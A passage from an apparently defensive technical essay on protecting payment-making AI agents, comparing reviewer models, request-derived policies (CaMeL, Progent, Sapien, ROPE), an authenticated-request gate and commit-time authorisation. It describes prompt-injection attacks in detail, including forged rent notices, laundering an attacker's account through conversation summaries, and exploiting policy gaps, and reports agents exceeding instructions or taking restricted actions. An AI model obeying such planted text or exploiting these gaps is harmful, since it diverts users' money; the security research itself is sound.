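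The chosen version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. A tenant's request to "sort out the rent" could lead to the same mistake.

Removing tool outputs also removes the record of where a value came from. If the user never mentioned a particular job number, Anthropic's reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. A payment reviewer with the same inputs would see that the tenant had never mentioned the new account number, but not where the number came from. That is enough reason to deny the payment, but the reviewer could not recognise a genuine change of account.

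OpenAI gives the reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, more to read. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically sees relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible updates as well as the user's messages. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases across three categories of attack. They also found that attackers could mislead the reviewer, and they do not expect such a system to provide firm guarantees.

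A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs cannot show which reviewer has the better inputs, because the agents differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks without a reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, the restricted reviewer, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

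### When the landlord really does change banks

The main objection to a small input surface is that it gives the engine less information to act on. Suppose the landlord really has moved to another bank and emails the new account number. The agent requests a payment to payee 3, and the engine, which does not read the email, sends $1,200 to the old account. If that account has closed, the money comes back and the rent is late.

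Reading the email would not have solved the problem, because a fraudster can send the same words. The engine would still lack evidence that what the email says is true, and that evidence has to come from a source the fraudster cannot write to.

A reviewer can gain useful information without reading more untrusted text, as work on coding agents shows. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past Anthropic's reviewer. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

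The table compares four ways to handle the landlord's new account.

| Remedy | Genuine change | Fraudulent email | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a model judge the email | Usually accepted | Accepted if it looks genuine | The fraudster can copy a genuine notice |
| Have the tenant phone the landlord on a known number and update the directory | Accepted after the call | Rejected if the tenant makes the call | Delay and carelessness |
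| Require a signature from a key the landlord registered with the lease | Accepted at once | Rejected unless the fraudster has the key | Few landlords have such a key |
| Look up the account in a directory run by a trusted third party | Accepted once the directory is up to date | Rejected unless the fraudster can change the directory | One compromised directory affects many tenants |

PACT offers a way to connect any of the last three remedies to a provenance check. In what Fan and colleagues call trusted discharge, an approved procedure issues a certificate that removes one specific objection to a value. A successful phone call could clear the new account number for use only as a payee, and the record would still show that the number first came from an email. *Causality Laundering* adds that the procedure must run outside the model, because otherwise the fraudster could persuade the model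 to issue the certificate.

If nobody can confirm the change, the engine should fail closed. A model may be less strict. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave six models company tasks in which the records either forbade an action or lacked the evidence needed to permit it. The models took the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records forbade it and in 10.3% when the evidence was missing. Without four privacy tasks, the difference shrank to 1.8 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

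The phone call suits the tenant best, because landlords seldom change banks. The call should involve more than clicking "approve". In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands that appeared among routine permission requests, and they did worse as the requests accumulated. The tenant could instead type in the account number that the landlord reads out over the phone. That would be too slow for a company with thousands of suppliers, which would do better to use signed changes or a trusted directory and call only the suppliers that have neither.

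## Who writes the policy for each task

The tenant could write a rent policy once because the landlord and the amount rarely change. Other payments are hard to list in advance. *Sapien*, a paper from Google (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week".

A fixed policy handles this request badly. If it allows transfers to anyone, a planted email can cause a theft even while the agent is only summarising the inbox. If it allows transfers only to listed payees, the agent may be unable to make the refund. A request-derived policy avoids both problems because software writes a new one for each task from the user's own request. The policy for the refund allows one transfer to last week's sender, and the policy for the inbox summary allows no transfers.

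*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) compared fixed policies with policies derived from the user's request on 20 file and email tasks. An agent with no policy completed 14.0 tasks on average. A fixed policy that blocked every change to files or email reduced this to zero, while one that blocked only deletion allowed 12.2. Request-derived policies allowed 12.0, but they also stopped the agent from obeying a planted email that told it to forward messages about security flaws. They allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test used one planted email and 20 invented tasks, so it illustrates the idea but does not measure how well it works.

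### What the policy writer may read

Nobody can write a policy by hand for every request, so these systems have a language model write it. The policy exists because language models are easy to manipulate, and the model that writes it has the same weakness. The usual solution is to keep that model away from anything an attacker could have written. In Sapien, it normally sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. Tiffany and colleagues do not assume that this model could resist a planted instruction.

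If the policy writer could also read the mailbox, a thief's email saying that refunds now go to a different account could lead it to put that account in the policy. Even a policy engine that worked correctly would then allow refunds to the thief's account.

The policy engine itself can safely use some untrusted data. For example, it may compare a proposed payee with the names in the transaction history, even though strangers wrote some of that history. A stranger can change the values being compared but not the rule that requires the comparison.

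The drawback is that the policy writer knows little about the user's circumstances. Tsai and Bagdasarian let developers add information they trust, such as file names and known email addresses. A policy can then restrict messages to one team's address instead of the whole company. But even an email address can contain a short planted instruction.

### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, uses two models, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. When the program needs a fact from an email, it calls a second model, which reads the email but has no tools. The second model can return a value, such as an account number, but cannot add a step to the program.

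A planted email can still make the second model return the wrong account number, so CaMeL also labels each value with its sources, as PACT does, and with who may read it. A policy checks these labels before each tool call.

CaMeLoT adds a check before the program starts. It converts the program into a diagram of its possible steps and tests every path against rules such as "no transfer may use an untrusted recipient or amount". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. Checking early avoids wasted work, but the diagram simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT can reject some safe programs.

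*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose its own steps. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules about which tool calls to allow and with which values. The policy engine denies any call that matches no rule.

Some tasks need permissions that become clear only later, so Progent can revise the policy after a tool returns a result. The model that proposes the revision may have read an attacker's text. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and let *P*′ be the proposed policy. A solver, which is a program that decides logical questions exactly, checks whether

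*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If a revision is shown to add no permissions, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval, so a manipulated model cannot quietly give the agent new permissions.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test approved every expansion automatically. Using the first policy without revisions reduced the rate to 2.5%, and human review of every policy reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the revisions needed approval. Progent does not stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, and a user can approve a bad revision.

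Later tests showed that these designs are robust but can reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked ten defences with text that adapted to each one. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, tested Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of the tasks with Progent and 46.7% with no defence. ROPE is a competing system, but the result fits the design, because a policy written at the start cannot anticipate everything an open-ended task will need.

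### The refund policy in Sapien

Sapien tries to reduce this loss by letting a policy refer to things the agent has not yet learned. A Sapien policy is a pattern that describes every permitted sequence of tool calls. A dot means one call must come before another. The `@` sign stores a call's details and result under a name, and `PREDICATE` refers to a Python function that checks a proposed value.

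The refund policy could look like this:

```
list_transactions@history . send_money(
    recipient=PREDICATE(sent_last_week),
    amount=PREDICATE(received_last_week))

def recent():
    return [t for t in history.result
            if t.incoming and is_last_week(t.date)]

def sent_last_week(recipient):
    return recipient in [t.sender for t in recent()]

def received_last_week(amount):
    return amount in [t.amount for t in recent()]
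```

The function `is_last_week` checks the date, and the field names depend on the bank's tools. The policy engine applies the pattern as follows:

1. At the start, it permits only `list_transactions` and denies everything else, including transfers.
2. When the bank returns the transactions, the engine stores them as `history`.
3. It permits a transfer only if the recipient sent money last week and the amount equals a payment received last week. Otherwise, it denies the call and tells the agent which check failed.
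4. After one transfer the pattern is complete, so the engine denies any further call.

An email asking for a refund to a new account fails at step 3. But each function receives only one of the two values, so an agent can still combine values from different payments. Suppose Ana sent the user $200 last week and a thief sent one cent. A hijacked agent could send $200 to the thief, since the thief is a recent sender and $200 is a recent amount. Changing `recent` to return nothing unless exactly one payment arrived that week would prevent this, but it would also deny the refund when the user's request could refer to two people. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien does not resolve vague requests itself and permits every action that fits the description.

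Other operators allow a choice between calls, repetition, or two subtasks whose steps the agent can mix in any order. The engine tracks every position in the pattern that the calls so far could have reached, along with the values stored on the way. It permits a new call only if at least one of those positions allows it.

Sapien can also leave part of a policy blank. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the initial policy permits only a visit to that page, followed by a gap marked `defer`. Once the page arrives, the policy writer reads it and fills the gap with rules for the listed tasks. Because the user has told the agent to follow the page, Sapien deliberately makes an exception to the rule about untrusted text, which lets anyone who can edit the page write part of the policy.

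Some conditions are too vague to check in code, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document. For these, a policy can use a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question. An attacker might fool that model, but its answer cannot permit a call that the other rules forbid.

### Testing Sapien against a hijacked agent

Most tests plant malicious text and count how often the agent follows it, so a model that ignores the text can make a weak policy look strong. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed the attacker already controlled the agent. For each attack, they asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

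They also assumed that the attacker controlled every other model that read untrusted data. The attacker chose the answer to every yes-or-no question, and a gap filled from attacker-controlled text permitted every tool call. Only the initial policy writer and gaps filled from clean data worked as intended.

Three automated checks then decided most cases. An attack counted as a failure if the policy completely forbade a tool the attack needed. It counted as a success if the policy permitted the benchmark's own example of the attack, or if an AI agent that could read the policy found another way to carry out the attack. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

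The tests used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. Toolathlon includes no attacks, so the researchers wrote attack goals that involved misusing the tools each task needed. The table compares Sapien with a simpler policy that is derived from the request and only lists the permitted tools.

| Test | Attacks | Ruled out by a tool list | Ruled out by Sapien |
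|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The tool list did much worse on Toolathlon because it cannot restrict how the agent uses a tool that the task requires. A refund needs `send_money`, so a list that permits the refund also permits a transfer to a thief. The top Toolathlon figure of 85% comes from only 40 attacks, so the 64.6% on the full set is more reliable.

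Neither benchmark measures payments alone. On AgentDojo, 82.1% of the attacks that Sapien did not rule out depended on the meaning of text, such as the contents of a message or instructions in a document that the user had told the agent to follow. One attacker goal, which only required the agent to output a certain sentence, accounted for 36% of the successful attacks. But some failures would matter for payments, including one where the policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be.

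Sapien had a small effect on the number of completed tasks. Across the four models, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On the full Toolathlon set, the success rate stayed within 4% of the rate without a policy. In the 20-task test, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

Many lost tasks involved a wrong guess about data that the policy writer had not seen. One request named the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". In another, the user asked to update a standing order for rent, but the bank had stored it as a one-time payment, so a check rejected the update.

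The added time was a larger drawback. Writing the policy took an average of 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model. Average total time per task rose from 12–62 seconds without a policy to 66–144 seconds with Sapien. A two-minute wait would be acceptable for the tenant's rent payment but might be too long for a shopper at a checkout.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

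Sapien's protection depends on the request coming from the user, but in a long session, the text that reaches the policy writer may come from somewhere else.

Progent normally writes its first policy once per session, which does not suit a user who makes several requests. Fei and colleagues tested this in sessions with two tasks. An agent with a policy based only on the first request completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when it had a new policy for each request. They therefore had Progent write a policy for every request, taking the latest user message as the request.

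When the harness compacts a conversation, it replaces earlier messages with a summary, and the latest user message may then be that summary. This happened in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex.

In one example, a user asks about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction description containing an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because the user only asked a question. Later, the harness summarises the conversation and records the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as a new request and writes a policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

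In a test with GPT-4o-mini writing the summaries, attacks after compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 with no defence, so Progent had lost almost all of its protective effect. Another comparison showed that the summary's position was the cause. The attacker's account number or other identifier appeared in 16 of 30 policies when the summary replaced the user's request, but in none of 28 when the same text appeared as a tool result.

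Newer models write safer summaries of planted instructions. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 marked the attacker's details as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. But they rarely marked a false account number when it looked like ordinary data.

The rent test shows why this matters. The user first gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which comes from the attacker, contains a different account number but no instruction to the agent. The harness then summarises the conversation, and the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

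| Model writing the policy | Allows the attacker's account, based on the summary | Allows it, based on the user's own words |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |

The summary placed the two account numbers side by side, so the policy often allowed both. When GPT-5.4 mini acted as the agent under policies based on the summary, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

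Neither Claude Code nor Codex uses Progent. The researchers gave summaries to Progent separately, so these figures do not measure thefts from either product. But the problem also appeared with summaries that Claude Code wrote in live sessions. When the false notice contained only a line labelled "Rent account", four of the five resulting policies allowed the agent to redirect the rent to the attacker.

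Designs that do not take their permissions from the latest user message resisted the attack better. The attack succeeded after compaction in 3 of 36 banking tests with CaMeL, which checks the source of each value. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's reviewer to treat summaries as written by the assistant.

### The retention bound

If a summary omits the attacker's account number, the policy will almost certainly not contain it. Fei and colleagues prove this with what they call the retention bound.

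Suppose the policy has at most *ℓ* characters and the account number has *h* bits of min-entropy, which means that any single guess is correct with a probability of at most 2⁻ʰ. If the policy writer sees neither the number nor any clue to it, the probability that the policy contains it is at most

*ℓ*² × 2⁻ʰ.

The proof treats every stretch of text in the policy as a guess at the account number. Each stretch has a starting point and an end point, so a policy of *ℓ* characters contains at most *ℓ*² stretches. Each one matches the account number with a probability of at most 2⁻ʰ. Adding these probabilities shows that the chance of any stretch matching is at most *ℓ*² · 2⁻ʰ.

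For a policy of 2,000 characters and a 60-bit account number, which is about 18 random digits, the calculation is

2,000² × 2⁻⁶⁰ ≈ (4 × 10⁶) ÷ (1.15 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹².

That is about one chance in 290 billion. Real account numbers can be easier to guess because some digits identify the bank. With only 30 unpredictable bits, the bound rises to about 0.4%.

The experiments agreed with the proof. Of 1,472 summaries, 918 omitted the attacker's identifier, and none of the 918 resulting policies contained it.

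Deleting account numbers from summaries is not a sufficient defence, because a policy can allow a payment to the attacker without containing the account number. If the policy permits transfers but doesn't restrict the recipient, the agent can pay anyone. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries that omitted the attacker's account number, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer. In a further test of 80 cases where the policy had this kind of gap, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 26, each time after reading the planted text again.

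### The text-only bound

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well a system can detect false records when it has only the text and no independent evidence of who wrote it.

Consider a notice that gives an account number for the rent. Let *p*_L be the probability that the policy allows a payment to that account when the landlord wrote the notice, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Let *P*_L and *P*_A be the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. Then

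*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The bound holds because the system's decision depends only on the text, which makes the decision a test for telling genuine notices from forged ones. The total variation distance is the largest difference any such test can produce between the rates at which it allows genuine and forged notices.

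If the distance is 0.10 and the policy allows 95% of genuine notices, it must also allow at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the landlord's style and format perfectly, the distance is 0, so the policy allows forged notices as often as genuine ones. A stricter policy would block more forgeries, but it would block the same share of genuine notices.

The newer models could recognise planted instructions but missed planted data because only the instructions looked out of place. A landlord has no reason to write an instruction to the tenant's AI agent, whereas a forged notice with a new account number can look exactly like a real one.

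The bound doesn't apply when the system has reliable evidence of authorship. In the rent test, the user had already given the landlord's account number. The original conversation recorded which messages came from the user, but the summary removed that evidence.

### The authenticated-request gate

Fei and colleagues' solution is to give the agent and the policy writer different versions of the conversation. The agent can read the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's original messages. Software called a gate checks that these messages are complete and unaltered:

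1. When a user message arrives, the harness adds a message authentication code, a tag that only someone with a secret key can create. The tag covers the exact text, the session, the source and a message number.
2. When the harness summarises the conversation, a trusted program copies the user's messages word for word. It adds another tag to the complete, ordered list.
3. Before Progent writes a policy, the gate checks every tag, the order of the messages and their total number. It then releases only the user's messages.

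If any check fails, the gate releases nothing and the policy engine denies every tool call. A developer can also let the harness tag results from a trusted tool, except for any part an outsider wrote.

Each check prevents a different attack. Without the individual tags, an attacker could add a fake user message. Without the tag on the list, an attacker could replace a newer request with an old one, because the old request's own tag would still be valid. Without the count, an attacker could remove the last message, so if the user had said "pay the plumber" and then "cancel that", the policy writer would see only the request to pay.

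Fei and colleagues prove that the policy writer receives exactly the user's messages or nothing, provided the tags are unforgeable and the trusted software works correctly. An attacker can stop a payment but cannot influence what the policy permits. The agent must not have access to the keys and counters, so the gate protects against an agent that edits saved conversations or memory files, but not against an attacker who takes over the harness process and its keys.

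The researchers tested the gate on 40 attacked AgentDojo tasks.

| What the policy writer read | What the agent read | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
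| User's messages through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, with no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

No attack succeeded through the gate while the agent read the summary. One attack succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, and it also succeeded without compaction. Moving the summary into a tool result worked almost as well in this test, with no successful attacks and 18 completed tasks, but it discards the user's earlier messages. In the rent test, the policy writer therefore saw only the request to pay and never restricted who could be paid. With the gate, the policy blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

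The tests also covered eight ways of tampering with the records, including copying, reordering and deleting messages. In 608 trials, the gate released either the user's exact messages or nothing. A simpler filter, based on OpenAI's approach, accepts every user message not labelled as a summary. It worked as well as the gate within a single program, but it accepted some copied messages when the agent could edit the saved conversation.

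Verification added less than half a millisecond per request in tests that replayed benchmark tasks. Nobody has yet reported how the gate performs in a commercial agent.

### When the user leaves the payee to a document

A user's genuine request to "pay the plumber's invoice in my inbox" does not contain an account number, so the gate cannot determine which payment to allow. If the policy allows any recipient, a forged invoice can redirect the payment, but if it allows none, the plumber cannot be paid.

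If the policy writer can read the invoice, the text-only bound applies again. The gate's tags prove what the user said, but they are the same whether the plumber or a thief wrote the invoice. Fei and colleagues prove that the bound still applies to any value the user did not provide, unless something else authenticates the value's source.

The tests included a version of this problem in which the user asked the agent to pay the rent as the notice instructed. Policies that GPT-4o wrote from the user's words alone never allowed payment to the attacker's account, while those written by GPT-5.5 allowed it in 8 of 80 cases. These low figures are only partly reassuring, because policies written without reading the notice would also have blocked most payments to a new account given in a genuine one.

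ROPE offers a partial solution by letting the user's request determine which sources to trust. If the tenant asks the agent to follow Alice's email about the rent, a model reads the request, but never the email, and selects Alice as a permitted source for the payee. When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary code checks that the account number appears in a message that the mail system has authenticated as Alice's, so an email that a stranger has signed "Alice" fails the check. For a refund, ROPE can use the bank's transaction records instead.

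On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE kept attack success to 0.3%, and the agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues also prove that if the task's rule restricts where a protected field's value may come from, a value found only in attacker-written text cannot reach that field.

This proof assumes that the attacker cannot send authenticated messages as Alice, which is false if a thief has broken into her mailbox. In the overseas supplier fraud, the false account number came from the managing director's own address, so an instruction to follow the director's emails could have allowed payment to that account. Stopping that fraud would still require one of the remedies for a landlord's new account, such as a registered signing key or a phone call.

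## Tying an approval to one exact payment

A payment can be wrong even if the policy is correct and the payee is genuine, because circumstances can change after the policy engine allows the payment and before the money leaves the account. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Suppose the tenant approves January's rent of $1,200 at nine in the morning. The policy engine allows the payment at noon, but the transfer waits in a queue until six. During the afternoon, any of these things could happen:

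- The tenant withdraws the approval because the landlord has agreed to deduct a repair bill.
- The landlord corrects the rent notice to $1,150.
- The landlord confirms a new account number by phone, and the tenant updates the directory.
- The tenant forgets about the agent and pays the rent by hand.

In all four cases, the transfer at six is identical to the one the engine allowed at noon, so comparing the two would not show that anything had changed. Agents tend to lengthen the delay between approval and payment because they may read, plan and wait for other software between steps. An attacker who controls the model's output can also hold back an approved request until the facts behind it have changed.

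The x402 protocol verifies a payment and settles it in separate steps, which leaves a gap between them. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that a seller who delivers after verification can end up unpaid if settlement then fails. This happened in up to 5.18% of cases in the paper's tests, even with an honest facilitator. On one live endpoint, a single payment unlocked the same content 248 times. In one variant, an observer could submit the buyer's authorisation before the seller's facilitator did, so the buyer paid and the server still refused access.

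### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European law already ties each approval to the details of one transfer. It requires strong customer authentication, which means at least two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a phone, for most online payments. For remote payments it also requires dynamic linking, which Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 defines. According to that text, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payment provider must ensure that

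- the payer knows the amount and the payee;
- the authentication code is specific to that amount and payee;
- the code it accepts corresponds to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to; and
- any change to either one invalidates the code.

The article leaves the method to the provider. A bank could use a secret key *K* to compute a message authentication code:

code = MAC(*K*; payee, amount, transaction number).

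If an attacker changes the landlord's account number after the tenant approves, the bank calculates a different code and rejects the transfer. The provider must also protect what the payer sees, because a code tied to the fraudster's account doesn't protect the tenant if the screen shows the landlord's name.

For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and the listed payees. As worded, this requirement would not stop someone from swapping the amounts in a batch that pays $1,200 to the landlord and $100 to the electricity company. A bank can prevent this by including each amount in the code.

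Dynamic linking detects changes to the transfer but not changes in the reasons for it, so none of the four events in the tenant's afternoon would invalidate the code.

The EU is about to replace the law behind these rules. In April, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated the final compromise text of a new Payment Services Regulation, which keeps the link to "a specific amount and a specific payee". Article 85a makes an exception for recurring transfers that the payee requests and the payer's bank initiates. The payer authenticates once, when setting up an agreement that states how often payments occur, their amount, and when the amount can vary. Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote for 14 December 2026, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force.

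### Links that agent payment software can leave out

AP2 ties an approval to the purchase as well as the transfer. The merchant must check that the hash in the Checkout Mandate matches the latest version of the checkout, so an approval fails if the basket later changes. AP2's protection against repeated use is weaker. An agent must not sign overlapping closed mandates under one open mandate, but AP2 only says that payment companies "may" reject them. A compromised agent would ignore that rule, so the protection depends on an optional check.

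In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues looked for missing links in AP2, x402 and two other protocols. They used Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Across 86 cases they found 40 previously undocumented problems, some of which they reproduced in real code.

AP2's software kit includes a function that verifies a chain of mandates. When the calling program supplied only the hash of the approved open checkout, the function accepted a payment that pointed to a different final checkout. It rejected the same payment when the program also supplied the expected transaction identifier, but a developer could forget to include that identifier.

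The AP2 code also matched payees inexactly. If two merchants had empty identifier fields, it compared their names and websites instead, so a different merchant with the same name and website passed as the approved one. In a third case, involving the Machine Payments Protocol, a server accepted a payment and then failed to deliver. A simple retry paid again, but retrying with the original credential avoided the second payment.

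These findings concern models, software kits and interface definitions. Jiang and colleagues do not present them as proven flaws in live payment services, which may add their own checks.

### Commit-time authorisation

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, which checks both the transfer and the reasons for it at the last moment when the system can still withhold the action. For payments, the execution point must find one approval that meets five conditions.

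| Condition | Who can confirm it | January's rent |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The approval service | The tenant approved this payment and has not withdrawn the approval |
| Current facts | Whoever keeps each record | The rent notice and account number have not changed since the approval |
| Completed prior steps | The service that runs each step | The tenant has finished any required phone call to the landlord |
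| Exact match | The payment service | The payee, amount, currency and obligation are the approved ones |
| Permitted route | The software that manages the task | Nobody has cancelled the task or replaced it with a newer one |

All five confirmations must name the same approval. If the tenant and a flatmate both approved the rent and the flatmate withdraws their approval, the tenant's approval is still enough, provided it meets every condition by itself.

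The check and the payment must also form one indivisible step, so that no one can withdraw the approval between them. A database can do this by locking the approval record, checking it, recording the payment and then releasing the lock. Withdrawing the approval before the lock stops the payment, but a withdrawal that arrives during the lock has to wait until the payment is recorded, which is too late to stop it.

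CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, sits in front of the execution point, collects signed statements from the services responsible for the facts, and looks for an approval with a complete set of them. This check is provisional, and the execution point makes the final check as it acts. The model can pass along an approval's identifier but cannot create or alter the statements.

CommitGate and the code that fetches current facts must both be trustworthy. In one test, that code falsely reported out-of-date facts as current, and the first check passed in all three test systems. A developer who expects the attacker to control the harness should therefore run these components outside it, as with any policy engine.

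### Two valid facts and no valid approval

Requiring every fact to belong to one approval prevents an error that is easy to make when several systems each report correctly. Santos-Grueiro's example involves a support ticket, but the same error can happen with an invoice.

A builder sends a company a $4,000 invoice for a finished roof repair, and Ana approves the payment. The builder then issues a second version of the invoice for the same amount, but this one covers materials for a repair next month. Ben approves the second version but withdraws his approval when he learns the work has not started. Nobody remembers to cancel Ana's approval.

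| | Still live? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's approval | Yes | No |
| Ben's approval | No | Yes |

A poorly designed policy engine makes two separate checks. The approval service confirms that there is a live approval to pay the builder $4,000, and Ana's approval satisfies that check. The invoice system confirms that someone approved the current version, which Ben did. Both checks pass, so the builder receives $4,000 for materials even though nobody currently agrees to that payment.

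For an approval *J*, let *L*(*J*) mean that it is live and *C*(*J*) that it was given for the current version. The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ∧ means "and". The careless engine checks

(∃*J*: *L*(*J*)) ∧ (∃*J*: *C*(*J*)),

which allows a different *J* in each half. The correct test is

∃*J*: (*L*(*J*) ∧ *C*(*J*)).

Neither Ana's approval nor Ben's passes the correct test. CommitGate applies that test by requiring each signed statement to include the identifier of the approval it supports. In an experiment built around this error, CommitGate refused the combined evidence, while a version without the identifier check allowed the change.

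The identifiers work only if the services use them correctly. A service that reused Ana's identifier, or attached the new version number to her old approval, would cause the same error even though the signatures were valid. A small company could avoid most of this setup by putting a hash of the invoice inside each approval. Santos-Grueiro has found the error only in constructed cases, so nobody knows how often it happens in practice.

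### Reservations that expire and work once

A single lock is possible only when one system holds both the approvals and the payments. A company's approval service and its bank are separate systems, so the bank cannot lock the company's records while it sends money.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which gives the execution point a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. For the builder's invoice, it would work like this:

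1. CommitGate finds an approval that meets all the conditions.
2. The approval service checks it again and signs a reservation. This names the approval, the policy version, the exact payment, the invoice version, an expiry time and a nonce.
3. The bank checks the signature, the payment details, the versions and the expiry time.
4. In one indivisible step, the bank makes the payment and records the nonce as used.

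The expiry time limits how out of date the approval can be. Let *τ* be the reservation's lifetime, and suppose each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time. If the approval service's clock reads *t* when it issues the reservation, the true time is at least *t* − *ε*. The bank stops accepting it when the bank's clock reads *t* + *τ*, and the true time is then at most *t* + *τ* + *ε*. The longest possible interval is therefore

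(*t* + *τ* + *ε*) − (*t* − *ε*) = *τ* + 2*ε*.

With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, the bank could act on an approval that is up to 11 seconds old. If Ben withdraws his approval three seconds after the reservation is issued, the bank can still pay. The reservation keeps this delay short and measurable but does not eliminate it. For a withdrawal to take effect immediately, the bank would have to check with the approval service again before paying, or the two systems would have to coordinate the final step.

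Very short reservations fail more often. In tests on cloud machines with 16 simultaneous requests for different records, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and almost all within 300. Those machines were in the same data centre zone, so a company and its bank would probably need longer reservations.

*AID-Guard*, a related design by Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), also requires a single-use permission for the exact request. On one of its paths, withdrawing the permission works until the system records the request as submitted. After that, the request is on its way to the provider and withdrawing the permission cannot stop it. Any design will have a point after which withdrawal is too late, because a bank cannot cancel a payment it has already completed.

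The basic x402 authorisation works much like a reservation, but it doesn't include an approval or an invoice version, so a wallet has to check both before signing.

### Evidence from coding and ticket systems

Santos-Grueiro's tests covered support tickets, customer orders, code publishing and similar tasks, but not payments. As with payments, the agent in these tasks acts on an approval it obtained earlier.

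The evidence that deployed products make these mistakes comes from 17 security advisories for the coding tool Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. These advisories are public notices of flaws that the developers have since fixed. In 12 cases, the approval never covered what the agent did. For example, Claude Code could install a different version of a plugin from the one the user had approved. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as when a user approved running a script and someone then rewrote it.

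The split suggests that a faster check would have helped in fewer than a third of these cases, and that the rest needed a more exact match. But 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose the advisories by fixed rules that excluded some kinds of flaw, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

#### Whether models notice a withdrawn approval

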